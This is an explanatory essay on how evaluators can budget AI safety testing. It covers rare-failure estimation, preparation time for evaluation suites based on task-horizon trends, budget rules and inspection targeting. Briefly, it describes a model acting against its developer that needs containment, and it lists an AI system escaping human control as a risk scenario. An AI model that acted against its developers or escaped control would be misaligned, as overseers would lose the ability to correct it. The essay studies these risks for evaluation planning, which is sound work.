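Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. At about $3.60 per run, the price of the airline tasks on Claude Opus 4.1, testing a single scenario would cost $108,000. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failure rates from fewer runs.

Running each test once can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely wording, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal random variation, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of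 them.

To avoid taking 10,000 samples per request, the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it once in ten. In 500 samples, the altered model gives that answer about 50 times. Each counts as 0.001 of a failure, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the researchers would have a 95% chance of never seeing the answer.

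The results matched those of direct sampling but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that small changes in wording greatly changed how often a model gave a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in 8 million attempts, but it gave one to one paraphrase of the question 28% of the time. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a very poor guide to the risk in use, and a planner should usually test many wordings before measuring any one precisely.

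The method is also limited because it requires access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that do not reason before answering, so it still needs testing on agents that work through many steps.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use versions of a model from before and after safety training. They partly undo the training, then go further in the same direction until failures are common enough to count. They use those failures to calculate the trained model's failure rate. Thirty-seven of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000 from about 1,000 graded answers. A factor of three is accurate enough to show whether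 a failure will happen daily or yearly in a product with a known number of uses, but not to compare two similar models.

A model in use will receive far more prompts than testers can try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a dangerous answer, then used the ten riskiest prompts to forecast the risk from a much larger number. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. This method assumes that the prompts in use come from the same mix as the test prompts, but attackers have good reason to use different ones.

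Outside evaluators who can only send prompts to a model cannot alter its internal activity or compare it with an earlier version. They would have to negotiate deeper access, or ask the developer to make the estimate and let them check it. Otherwise, if a test finds no failures, they can report only the zero-failure bound.

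## Dividing effort between present harms and future risks

Planners can't allocate test runs until someone has built a suitable test. Tests for present harms usually exist, though many need improvement. Often no test exists yet for the systems developers may release in a year or two, and the specialists who could build one are busy with other work. Planners therefore have to divide effort between improving baseline evaluations for present harms and building forward-looking evaluations for more capable systems.

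A team with six free months could extend a test for romance scams from text to phone calls, and would probably find faults in models people already use. Or it could build a simulated company network that would take a skilled attacker three weeks to break into. That test would reveal little while every model fails it, but in two years it might be the only one hard enough to measure the newest models.

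Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, describe a dispute between researchers who focus on present harms and those who focus on future risks. The first group tends to call long-term worries overblown and a distraction from real problems. Some in the second group reply that the problems they work on are far bigger than everyone else's.

### The case for present harms

Planners can count and interview the victims of harms that are already occurring. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch has asked for attention to known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and loss of privacy, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) recount in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and asked for serious discussion of actual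 risks.

Evaluators can also check tests for present harms against real use. If a test predicts that a chatbot will help with 2% of scam requests and usage records show 6%, the team knows within weeks that its test misses most of the problem. A team that builds a test for a future danger may wait years to find out whether the test measured the right thing.

Companies are also easier to hold accountable for present harms. A regulator can compare a company's test results with complaints about a product and demand a repair. Outsiders can hardly check a company's claim that it is preparing for systems nobody has built yet, and the company may meanwhile face less criticism for its current products.

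The best reply is that the visibility of a harm's victims is a poor guide to its size. A catastrophe produces no complaints until it happens. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That comparison no longer fits some risks, since OpenAI now places Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

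### The case for future risks

A shop can still issue a refund that its AI assistant wrongly refused, but nobody can undo a pandemic or retrieve a dangerous model that thieves have copied thousands of times. Tests can help prevent irreversible harms only if they are run beforehand. The scale of the possible effects also matters. Open Philanthropy said it worked on advanced AI because, all else equal, it prefers to focus on developments that would affect more people more deeply.

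The social scientist David Collingridge described a more general difficulty with new technology, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Nobody can predict a technology's effects well before people use it widely, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change. For example, a hospital that tests an AI assistant before buying it can still choose another product, but knows little about how nurses will use it. Three years later, the hospital has plenty of data, but its staff depend on the assistant and its records only work with it.

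In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) apply the dilemma to Google DeepMind's testing and recommend evaluating at several points in a model's development. Testing during training leaves the most room to change the model, but evaluators must first work out which early signals predict later harm. Testing after release measures actual harm more accurately, but leaves less room to change the model.

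The University of Cambridge paper *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* suggests looking 5 to 15 years ahead, when effects are close enough to study but not yet entrenched. That range suits research on schools or the labour market but is too long for designing test tasks, because if models' task horizons doubled every four months, they would double 15 times in five years.

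Those who prioritise present harms can argue that, if early predictions are poor, a team may spend a year building a test for a danger that never appears while people suffer harms the team could have found. A planner who prioritises future risks therefore needs both a frightening scenario and a reason to think the test will still be relevant when it is ready.

### Whether attention to one displaces the other

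Some critics go further and argue that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

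Reading headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. People considered these harms more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they read.

In the second experiment, however, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance. The evidence therefore favours Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion but does not rule out a small effect.

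Swoboda and colleagues examined the premises of the same claim. One is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distract from present problems. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about existential risk. They add that more investment could also fund work on current harms. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks, but readers can judge the argument on its merits.

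Neither paper measured what organisations spend. People can worry about present harms and future risks at the same time, but a week that a biologist spends on one test is not available for another. If a team's budget is fixed, more testing of one kind means less of the other, and the planner has to decide how much of this displacement is worthwhile. If public concern about catastrophe persuades a government to enlarge the budget, both kinds of testing may grow. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion looks more like displacement.

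### Shared methods and causes

Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that both sides divide the issues wrongly, because "near-term" and "long-term" each combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The table applies these questions to four scenarios.

| Scenario | How advanced the AI is | When the effects occur | Certainty | Extremity |
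|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital assistant gives a wrong dose | Current | At once | High | One patient at a time |
| Loan software keeps refusing one ethnic group | Current | Over decades | Moderate | Millions of people poorer |
| Criminals use an agent to attack a power grid | Current or slightly better | At once | Low | A region or country |
| An AI system escapes human control | Much more advanced | Possibly permanent | Very low | Possibly everyone |

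The loan software example shows why two categories are too few. Today's AI causes the damage, but most of it comes later. A team that tests only for immediate harm would overlook this damage, as would one that tests only advanced AI.

Separating the questions also makes disagreements easier to resolve. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that Bostrom's argument never assumed such systems were close. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether work done now would help. Two people arguing over a testing budget should establish whether they disagree about when the harm might occur, how large it would be, or whether the test would help.

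Experts do not divide neatly into two groups either. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, at most 27% of the experts placed any one risk among their top three concerns. Disinformation, which already occurs, was a top-three concern for 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities were for 21.6%.

Weidinger and colleagues report that testing for established harms, such as bias and threats to child safety, uses much the same methods, software and institutions as testing for emerging ones, such as help with biological weapons. Both kinds of test need prompts that the model's developers have not seen, and people or software to grade the answers. This is a good reason to build tools once and share them. But a child-safety specialist can't write questions about viruses, so sharing tools reduces competition for staff but doesn't end it. Google DeepMind can afford to employ both kinds of specialist, while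 a small institute may have to choose.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms from AI can contribute to later catastrophes by magnifying other dangers. For instance, if AI-generated falsehoods led people to distrust health officials, a later pandemic could kill more people. The paper proposes mechanisms but leaves their likelihood to later research. A planner should therefore ask for a specific path from a present harm to a catastrophe before counting work on that harm as work on future risks too.

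*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) offers a more practical reason for cooperation. People concerned about the long term should care about the policies and research habits adopted now, because these could shape what happens with advanced systems. Their forecasts and contingency plans can also help people working on current problems. Even so, tests for present harms and tests for future risks differ in when the work has to start.

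### Preparation time

Preparation time is how long a team needs to build and check a test before anyone can rely on it. It matters because models keep improving while the team works.

Suppose a suite of tasks can measure task horizons of up to 16 hours. The best models stand at 4 hours and double every four months. They reach 8 hours after four months and 16 hours after eight, which exhausts the suite. If a new suite takes twelve months to build, nobody can measure the best models properly for four months, even if the team starts today. In general,

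months until exhaustion = doubling time × log₂(ceiling ÷ current horizon).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the current horizon and the ceiling, which is two in this case. The latest safe starting date is the date of exhaustion minus the preparation time. The table shows how much this starting date depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Months until exhaustion | Months without a suitable suite | Latest safe start |
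|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 | 8 | 8 months ago |
| 4 months | 8 | 4 | 4 months ago |
| 7 months | 14 | 0 | In 2 months |

The team also has to build tasks well beyond the reach of today's models. When it finishes in month 12, models will be able to do 32-hour tasks, so a suite whose longest tasks take 64 hours would last only four months. To last a year, the suite needs tasks of up to 256 hours, or more than six working weeks. Paying one expert $100 an hour to attempt a 256-hour task costs $25,600.

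Bova and colleagues model dangerous-capability testing and find that starting late requires more investment in less time. Without earlier results, a team that starts late also knows less about how fast the danger is growing, so it is more likely to build tests at the wrong level of difficulty.

### METR's ceiling in 2026

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks agents' task horizons on more than a hundred software tasks. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a task horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that the tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. This is close to the point that the imaginary team in the worked example reaches in month eight.

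METR published an update on 20 November, more than six months later. If models' time horizons doubled every four months in between, they would have grown from 16 hours to nearly 50. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new measurements include tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more tasks without a clear right answer. But longer tasks have not solved the measurement problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

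Another METR result suggests that the time needed to prepare evaluations won't shrink as fast as models improve. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. If that holds for other kinds of evaluation, people will have to keep designing the tests while AI speeds up model development.

Planners also have to choose which doubling time to use. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that task horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America gives a figure of four months. In the example, the team is four months late if the doubling time is four months, and two months early if it is seven.

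The pace could increase again. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The estimate doesn't translate directly into task horizons, but it gives planners good reason to include the table's two-month row in their calculations.

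Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A planner should estimate the doubling time from models whose time horizons already exceed 30 minutes.

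In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that such benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, which show that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can grade and that real work is messier.

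Naam's evidence is a strong reason to expect some harms later than the chart suggests, but a weaker reason to delay a new suite. Once models can solve the tasks in a suite, evaluators can't use it to tell whether a new model is slightly or vastly better than the last, whether or not the models do as well in an office. Naam's evidence is more useful for designing the new suite, which should include more tasks with incomplete instructions and no automatic grade.

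### Bova's simulation of late detection

A suite can also fail because the budget doesn't cover its hardest tasks. In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) simulated how much this would delay evaluators in noticing a dangerous model.

Bova used METR's data to predict models' abilities every three months from 2025 to 2030, with task horizons doubling about every seven months. In the same data, a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run. He defined a "gold standard" evaluation as one with tasks ranging from those the current model solves 90% of the time to those it solves 10%. When the simulated evaluators could not afford the full evaluation, they dropped the hardest tasks first.

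Because cost doubles with length, the hardest tasks take up most of the budget. With Bova's cost formula, an evaluation that covers tasks from 1 to 256 hours loses about half its range of hours when it loses half its budget:

| Share of the full budget | Longest task the evaluators can afford |
|---|---|
| 100% | 256 hours |
| 50% | About 129 hours |
| 25% | About 65 hours |
| 10% | About 27 hours |

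Bova set the danger threshold at a task horizon of 2²⁰ seconds (about 291 hours, or 12 days without a break). He compared two ways of deciding whether a model had crossed it. The weighted score, which resembles common practice, gives more credit for harder tasks and raises an alarm when the total is high enough. The logistic method, which METR uses, fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

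The weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. With less, it triggered the alarm late, and the smaller the budget, the more likely it was never to trigger it. For example, suppose a test has five levels worth 1 to 5 points, for a maximum of 15, and the alarm is set at 9. If the evaluators drop the top two levels to save money, the maximum falls to 6, so no model can trigger the alarm.

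The logistic method worked well even with large budget cuts and showed no such delay. A model that solves nearly every 30-hour task can probably do longer ones too, and the curve uses that information. Bova therefore recommends using this method more widely where appropriate.

The simulation probably makes the logistic method look better than it is, because the simulated models' successes follow the same kind of curve that the method assumes. Fithian's results suggest that real models do not follow it exactly, and METR's own warning about figures above 16 hours shows how weak the method becomes when a model solves nearly everything. Bova also found that the curve's steepness varied considerably between real models, but he used the average for all of them. He counted only the cost of running the AI, and leaves researchers' time and the effects of weak elicitation for later work.

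The seven-month doubling time may also be out of date. At that rate, models would go from the 110 minutes METR measured for OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, to Bova's threshold in about 51 months, in mid-2029. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, with a doubling time of four months, they would reach it in about 17 months, in the second half of 2027. An institute that budgeted for the slower trend would have almost two years less than it expected.

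The earlier model by Bova and colleagues helps with the related choice of how difficult the new tests should be. They put danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. Thin but even testing along the whole scale had just under a 10% chance of missing that an AI model had crossed the threshold. That chance rose to 40% when there was almost no testing above level 6, and exceeded 80% when the threshold itself was in the barely tested range.

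Putting every test at the threshold is also a mistake. Evaluators would detect no progress as models approached it, and might cut their budget because no danger had appeared. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current models' level and tests of more severe dangers. The imaginary team would therefore include tasks of 20 or 30 hours in the new suite as well as tasks of 256 hours.

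### When today's models are a poor guide

Forward-looking evaluations often test for precursor capabilities, easier skills that should appear before a dangerous one. If the precursor is absent, the developer assumes it can safely train a somewhat larger model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that nobody has justified this assumption.

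A dangerous skill may emerge soon after its precursor, before the next scheduled test. If a company tests its model every January and July, the model could learn to find software flaws in February and to exploit them without human help in April. The same improvement in reasoning could also produce both skills at once, or a breakthrough could produce the dangerous skill without the expected precursor.

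A new way of using an existing model can have the same effect. In one security test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. A planner who used the 5% figure to forecast the next model's ability would have underestimated what the current model could already do.

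This objection is a strong argument against treating a clean result as permission to wait, but a weaker one against building difficult tests early, because a test can be useful without predicting anything. If the simulated company network is ready when a model suddenly becomes able to break into it, the developer can find out before release. Barnett and Thiergart accept that thorough tests could in principle catch a sudden increase in misuse risk before release, if evaluators are better than attackers at finding what the model can do.

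They are more pessimistic about a model that acts against its developer. Training such a model or using it inside the company could already be dangerous, so a test after training may come too late. For that risk, some of the effort a planner would put into forecasting is better spent on containment and on testing during training.

### Four rules for 100 staff-weeks

Planners can divide a budget by several different rules, and the choice of rule can matter more than small differences in the estimates. Suppose an institute has 100 staff-weeks a year. It is responsible for nine current uses of AI, and a basic evaluation of each takes five staff-weeks, or 45 in total. The new suite of long tasks takes 60 staff-weeks and at least twelve months to complete. As before, models will exhaust the old suite in eight months.

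**A fixed minimum for baselines** reserves time for the basic evaluations before anything else. The institute spends 45 weeks on them and, in this example, is assumed to spend the other 55 on the new suite. The rule prevents an enormous but speculative danger from taking up the time needed to protect people who are already at risk. Its weakness is that somebody has to define "basic", and each department has a reason to expand its own minimum.

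**Fixed shares** give each kind of work a set percentage, such as 70% for baselines and 30% for future risks. They are easy to check and hard to divert to other work in a crisis. They may also suit people who disagree about why testing matters. *Bridging the gap* proposes that the near-term and long-term camps make an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which both accept a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. But the work itself gives no basis for choosing 30% over another figure.

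**Equal marginal value** means moving weeks from one kind of work to the other until an extra week is worth the same in both. Suppose baselines are worth $400,000 × √weeks and forward-looking work is worth $200,000 × √weeks, so four times the work of either kind is worth twice as much. The best split of 100 weeks is then 80 on baselines and 20 on forward-looking work, at which point an extra week of either is worth about $22,000.

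That answer depends heavily on the estimates. If forward-looking work were worth four times as much ($800,000 × √weeks), the best split would reverse to 20–80, with the larger share going to forward-looking work. Estimates of catastrophic risk can easily be wrong by much more than a factor of four. Small errors in the split matter much less. With the original figures, a 70–30 split loses less than 1% of the total value.

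Ranking work by starting date gives priority to work that will be late unless it begins now. The new suite is already four months late, so it gets its full 60 weeks and baselines get 40. This rule accounts for preparation time but not for whether a test is worth having. Anyone who wants money for a project can also exploit the rule by claiming that the project's deadline is close.

The table assumes that the institute keeps the same split every year until the suite is ready.

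| Rule | Baseline weeks | Forward-looking weeks | Current uses tested | New suite ready | Months without a suitable suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | 45 | 55 | 9 of 9 | Month 13 | 5 |
| Fixed shares | 70 | 30 | 9 of 9, some in more depth | Month 24 | 16 |
| Equal marginal value | 80 | 20 | 9 of 9, most in more depth | Month 36 | 28 |
| Starting dates | 40 | 60 | 8 of 9 | Month 12 | 4 |

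Fixed shares give a particularly bad result. By month 24, the length of the tasks models can complete will have doubled six times, from 4 hours to 256. If the institute designed the suite with a ceiling of 256 hours, models will reach that ceiling on the day the suite is finished.

Equalising marginal value gives an even worse result because the square-root formula assigns value to a third of a suite, which measures nothing. The institute can correct this by treating the suite as all or nothing. Moving 60 of the 100 weeks of baseline work to the suite would reduce the value of the baseline work by about $1.47 million, so the suite is worth building now if having it in a year is worth more than that.

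A planner can't fully meet both the fixed minimum and the starting date, since 45 and 60 add up to 105. The planner could delay the suite by a month or leave one of the nine uses untested. Leaving out the lowest-risk use might be reasonable, unless its users have no other protection.

Sharing work between the plans is better than either alternative. If both plans include ten weeks to build the same software for running agents and grading their answers, the institute can build it once and reduce the total to 95 weeks. If the doubling time is seven months, the suite need not start for another two months, so only 50 of its 60 weeks fall within this year, and the total is 95 even without sharing.

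A sensible order is therefore to do the minimum work on current harms first, then valuable work that is due to start, and then to allocate the remaining time according to marginal value. With shared software, the institute would have five weeks left for that last step.

Other organisations would split their effort differently using the same order. A hospital can't build a suite of six-week hacking tasks and doesn't need one, so it should spend nearly all of its 100 weeks testing the assistants its nurses and patients use. A public institute could spend most of its time on future risks if it can rely on hospitals and banks to test their own products. If it can't, it has to keep enough staff to test for the harms those deployers miss.

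## Checking and revising the allocation

An institute can divide its 100 staff-weeks sensibly and still have its priorities wrong, because every rule for dividing them relies on estimates. Its test results may not reveal the mistake, since if the planner ranks a dangerous use too low, nobody tests it and the records contain nothing bad about it. To find such mistakes, the planner needs information the plan would not produce, such as complaints, incidents and tests of uses that ranked too low to be chosen.

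### Which reports to follow up

Regulators and developers usually receive more reports of problems than they can investigate. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates a supervisory body that can handle about half the work its reports create. On average, the body receives 25 reports a month from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and 5 from experts.

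Each report has a handling cost, a potential damage, and an accessibility between 0 and 1, which measures how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem. From these, the supervisor calculates

priority = ln(1 + accessibility × potential damage).

The researchers ran four policies 100 times each over 15 simulated months, using the first three months to set the supervisor's capacity. The last column of the table is the average damage divided by the average cost.

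| Policy | Average potential damage per report handled | Average cost per report | Damage addressed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.60 | 21 |
| Random order | 205 | 8.17 | 25 |
| Highest priority first | 559 | 11.18 | 50 |
| High priority, balanced across types of risk | 458 | 9.67 | 47 |

Handling the highest-priority reports first means handling fewer reports overall, because serious ones take more effort. For the same total effort, it still addresses about 2.4 times as much potential damage as first come, first served. The balanced policy gives up only about 5% of that, which is a small loss for a supervisor who doubts the damage estimates.

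Under first come, first served, the supervisor mostly handled privacy and misinformation risks, because users report these most. Both priority policies led the supervisor to give more attention to security, ethics and long-term effects on society, and less to reports from ordinary users.

Cebrian and colleagues then modelled how people react to the supervisor's choices. In their model, a group's incentive to report rises if the supervisor handles more of its reports than expected, and falls if the supervisor handles fewer. Experts became keener to report, while users and public testers lost interest. Security problems declined because they were handled, while neglected problems with user experience and content moderation returned.

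Suppose users expect the supervisor to handle half of their reports, but it handles only 20%, so their incentive to report falls by 15% a month. After five months, the incentive would reach the model's minimum, which is half its starting level. If reporting fell in proportion, 25 reports a month would become about 12, even if the AI systems had not improved. A planner who mistook the drop for an improvement might give users even less attention.

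Much of this follows from the researchers' assumptions. They scaled damage by 500 in expert reports and by 100 in user reports, and their simulated users never report security problems. They modelled the loss of interest with an equation rather than observing real people. The logarithm is also questionable. Raising accessibility × damage from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the priority, so the supervisor would choose three smaller problems over one that is 100 times as bad as each and takes the same total time.

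The researchers also applied two of the policies, highest priority first and first come, first served, to 152,296 ChatGPT conversations flagged as toxic. As expected, the priority policy dealt with the high-scoring conversations sooner. But they estimated damage from an automated toxicity score, which would probably miss a polite romance scam, and accessibility from the number of turns. The check shows that the sorting works on real conversations, but it does not test the finding that matters most to a planner, that neglected users stop reporting.

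### Evidence from workplace inspections

Better evidence on targeting comes from workplace safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners oversee about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them. From 1999 to 2014, one OSHA programme targeted workplaces that had reported the highest injury rates two years earlier.

Local offices often could not inspect every workplace on their lists. An office entered the number it could manage, and software drew that many at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used these draws to compare similar workplaces. Their sample had 16,141 entries from the 2001 to 2010 lists, and the software had assigned 6,977 of them to inspection.

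The assigned workplaces had nearly 4% fewer serious injuries (those causing days off work) over five years than the comparison group. That difference understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA eventually inspected 28% of the comparison group and never reached about a fifth of the assigned workplaces. Johnson and colleagues estimate that an actual inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries, a 9% reduction. According to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), that benefit is worth about $125,000, or 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

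The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, gives an earlier estimate of 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, with p = 0.07. That analysis covered a shorter period and did not adjust for inspections in the comparison group. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* reports a larger effect from the researchers' previous study, in California, where injury rates fell 9.4% after random inspections.

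The researchers also estimated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have prevented under other targeting rules.

| Where OSHA sends its inspectors | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Highest injury rates two years earlier (the actual rule) | 1.0 |
| Worst injury records over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
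| Largest predicted reduction from an inspection | 2.2 |

Using the four-year record requires no machine learning and achieves three-quarters of the possible gain. Because a single bad year is often bad luck, several in a row are better evidence of a lasting problem. These gains are estimates from past data, and OSHA did not try the alternative rules.

Reported injuries can also mislead. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) says that targeting by injury rate sent inspectors to many fully compliant firms. It missed dangerous firms with low rates, because they reported inaccurately or because their hazards had not yet caused serious harm.

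### What carries over to AI

A planner who ranks AI uses by last month's complaints is repeating OSHA's mistake, and could easily improve the ranking by using a longer record. The study also supports ranking by how much an inspection would achieve, although ranking by predicted injuries worked almost as well. The two rankings may differ more for AI, because an evaluation only produces a result, which the developer may ignore. An OSHA visit itself pressures a firm to make repairs, since inspectors point out hazards and the agency can impose fines.

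OSHA also had thousands of comparable workplaces, a harm it could count, and ten years of records. A health regulator overseeing thousands of hospitals with similar AI assistants could run much the same study, but a public institute testing six frontier models for catastrophic risks could not. There are too few models to compare, developers replace them within months, and the harm may never have occurred.

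It is unclear whether the threat of testing makes anyone more careful. Workplaces just above the cut-off for OSHA's inspection list were about 30 percentage points more likely to face an inspection than those just below it. Among workplaces that were not inspected, Johnson and colleagues found no difference in later injuries between the two groups. But OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list, and its cut-offs changed from year to year. An AI developer that knows which tests are coming, by contrast, can prepare for them and may neglect whatever they don't cover.

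Conversable Economist recommends keeping some randomness in inspections, partly because it keeps firms "a little on their toes". The study gives little support for that reason, but it suggests that randomness is useful because it made it much easier for researchers to measure what the inspections achieved and to discover how much better OSHA could have chosen where to inspect.

### Forecasts before tests

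Planners can check their judgement by writing down, before each test, how likely they think each result is and what decision would follow from it. Afterwards they can calculate a Brier score, where 0 is perfect. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of failure and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

Suppose a planner gives each of ten low-ranked uses a 10% chance of failing its evaluation, and four fail. The Brier score, where lower is better, is (4 × 0.9² + 6 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.33. A forecast of 40% for each would have scored 0.24. If 10% had been right and the results were independent, four or more failures would happen only about 1.3% of the time. The planner should therefore raise the estimates for similar uses that nobody has tested.

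Forecasts of whether a result will change a decision need a separate score from forecasts of the result itself. If the planner expected six of the ten results to change a decision and only one did, the tests are less valuable than the planner thought, even if the planner predicted the results accurately.

A planner can also get a good score by running tests with obvious results, so a reviewer should check how uncertain the forecasts were. A planner cannot score a forecast of a catastrophe that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, only forecasts of related test results, such as whether a model will break into a simulated network.

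Recording plans in advance also helps outsiders judge the results. Johnson and colleagues published their analysis plan in July 2015 and an updated version in January 2016. They chose a statistical method without looking at which workplaces OSHA had assigned, by testing the candidates on 500 sets of made-up assignments, for which the true effect was zero. Readers can see from the published plan that the 4% figure came from the analysis specified beforehand.

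### A random reserve

Forecasts help only with uses that somebody tests, so a planner should reserve some effort for low-ranked uses chosen at random. OSHA now does something similar when it chooses workplaces to inspect. The US Department of Labor (2025) announced that OSHA could select workplaces with injury rates markedly below their industry's average, as well as those that failed to submit their data. *OSHA's Updated Site-Specific Targeting Inspection Plan Just Took Effect*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that OSHA draws a random sample of the non-reporters and typically includes low-rate workplaces to check that its list is accurate.

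Suppose an institute reserves 10 of its 100 staff-weeks. Four of its 40 low-ranked uses have a serious, undiscovered fault.

| How the institute spends the ten weeks | Uses tested | Chance of finding at least one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluations, five weeks each, that always find the fault | 2 | 19% |
| Quick checks, half a week each, that find the fault 80% of the time | 20 | 88% |

The reserve should therefore usually go to many quick checks, with a full evaluation of anything suspicious. The 10% share is arbitrary, and an institute that keeps finding faults this way should increase it. Software should make the random selection, as it did for OSHA's local offices, because planners who pick the uses themselves will tend to pick convenient ones.

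The results also show how common faults are among low-ranked uses in general. Results from the main plan cannot show this.

### Events that call for a new ranking

Some events change the ranking itself, and the planner should respond to them before the next scheduled test.

| Event | What it changes | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| An incident or near miss | The likelihood of harm | Whether other uses could fail in the same way |
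| A new tool | Likelihood and severity | Harms that were impossible without the tool |
| A new group of users | Exposure, and the chance that somebody notices an error | Which human checks no longer apply |
| A saturated test | How much the planner can still learn from it | Whether a harder test exists |

The dosage assistant had a 1% error rate over 20,000 uses a year, but nurses and pharmacists caught most of the errors, so only ten led to harmful failures. If the hospital lets patients use the same model at home and they follow its advice, just 2,000 questions at the same error rate would lead to 20 harmful failures, twice as many as before.

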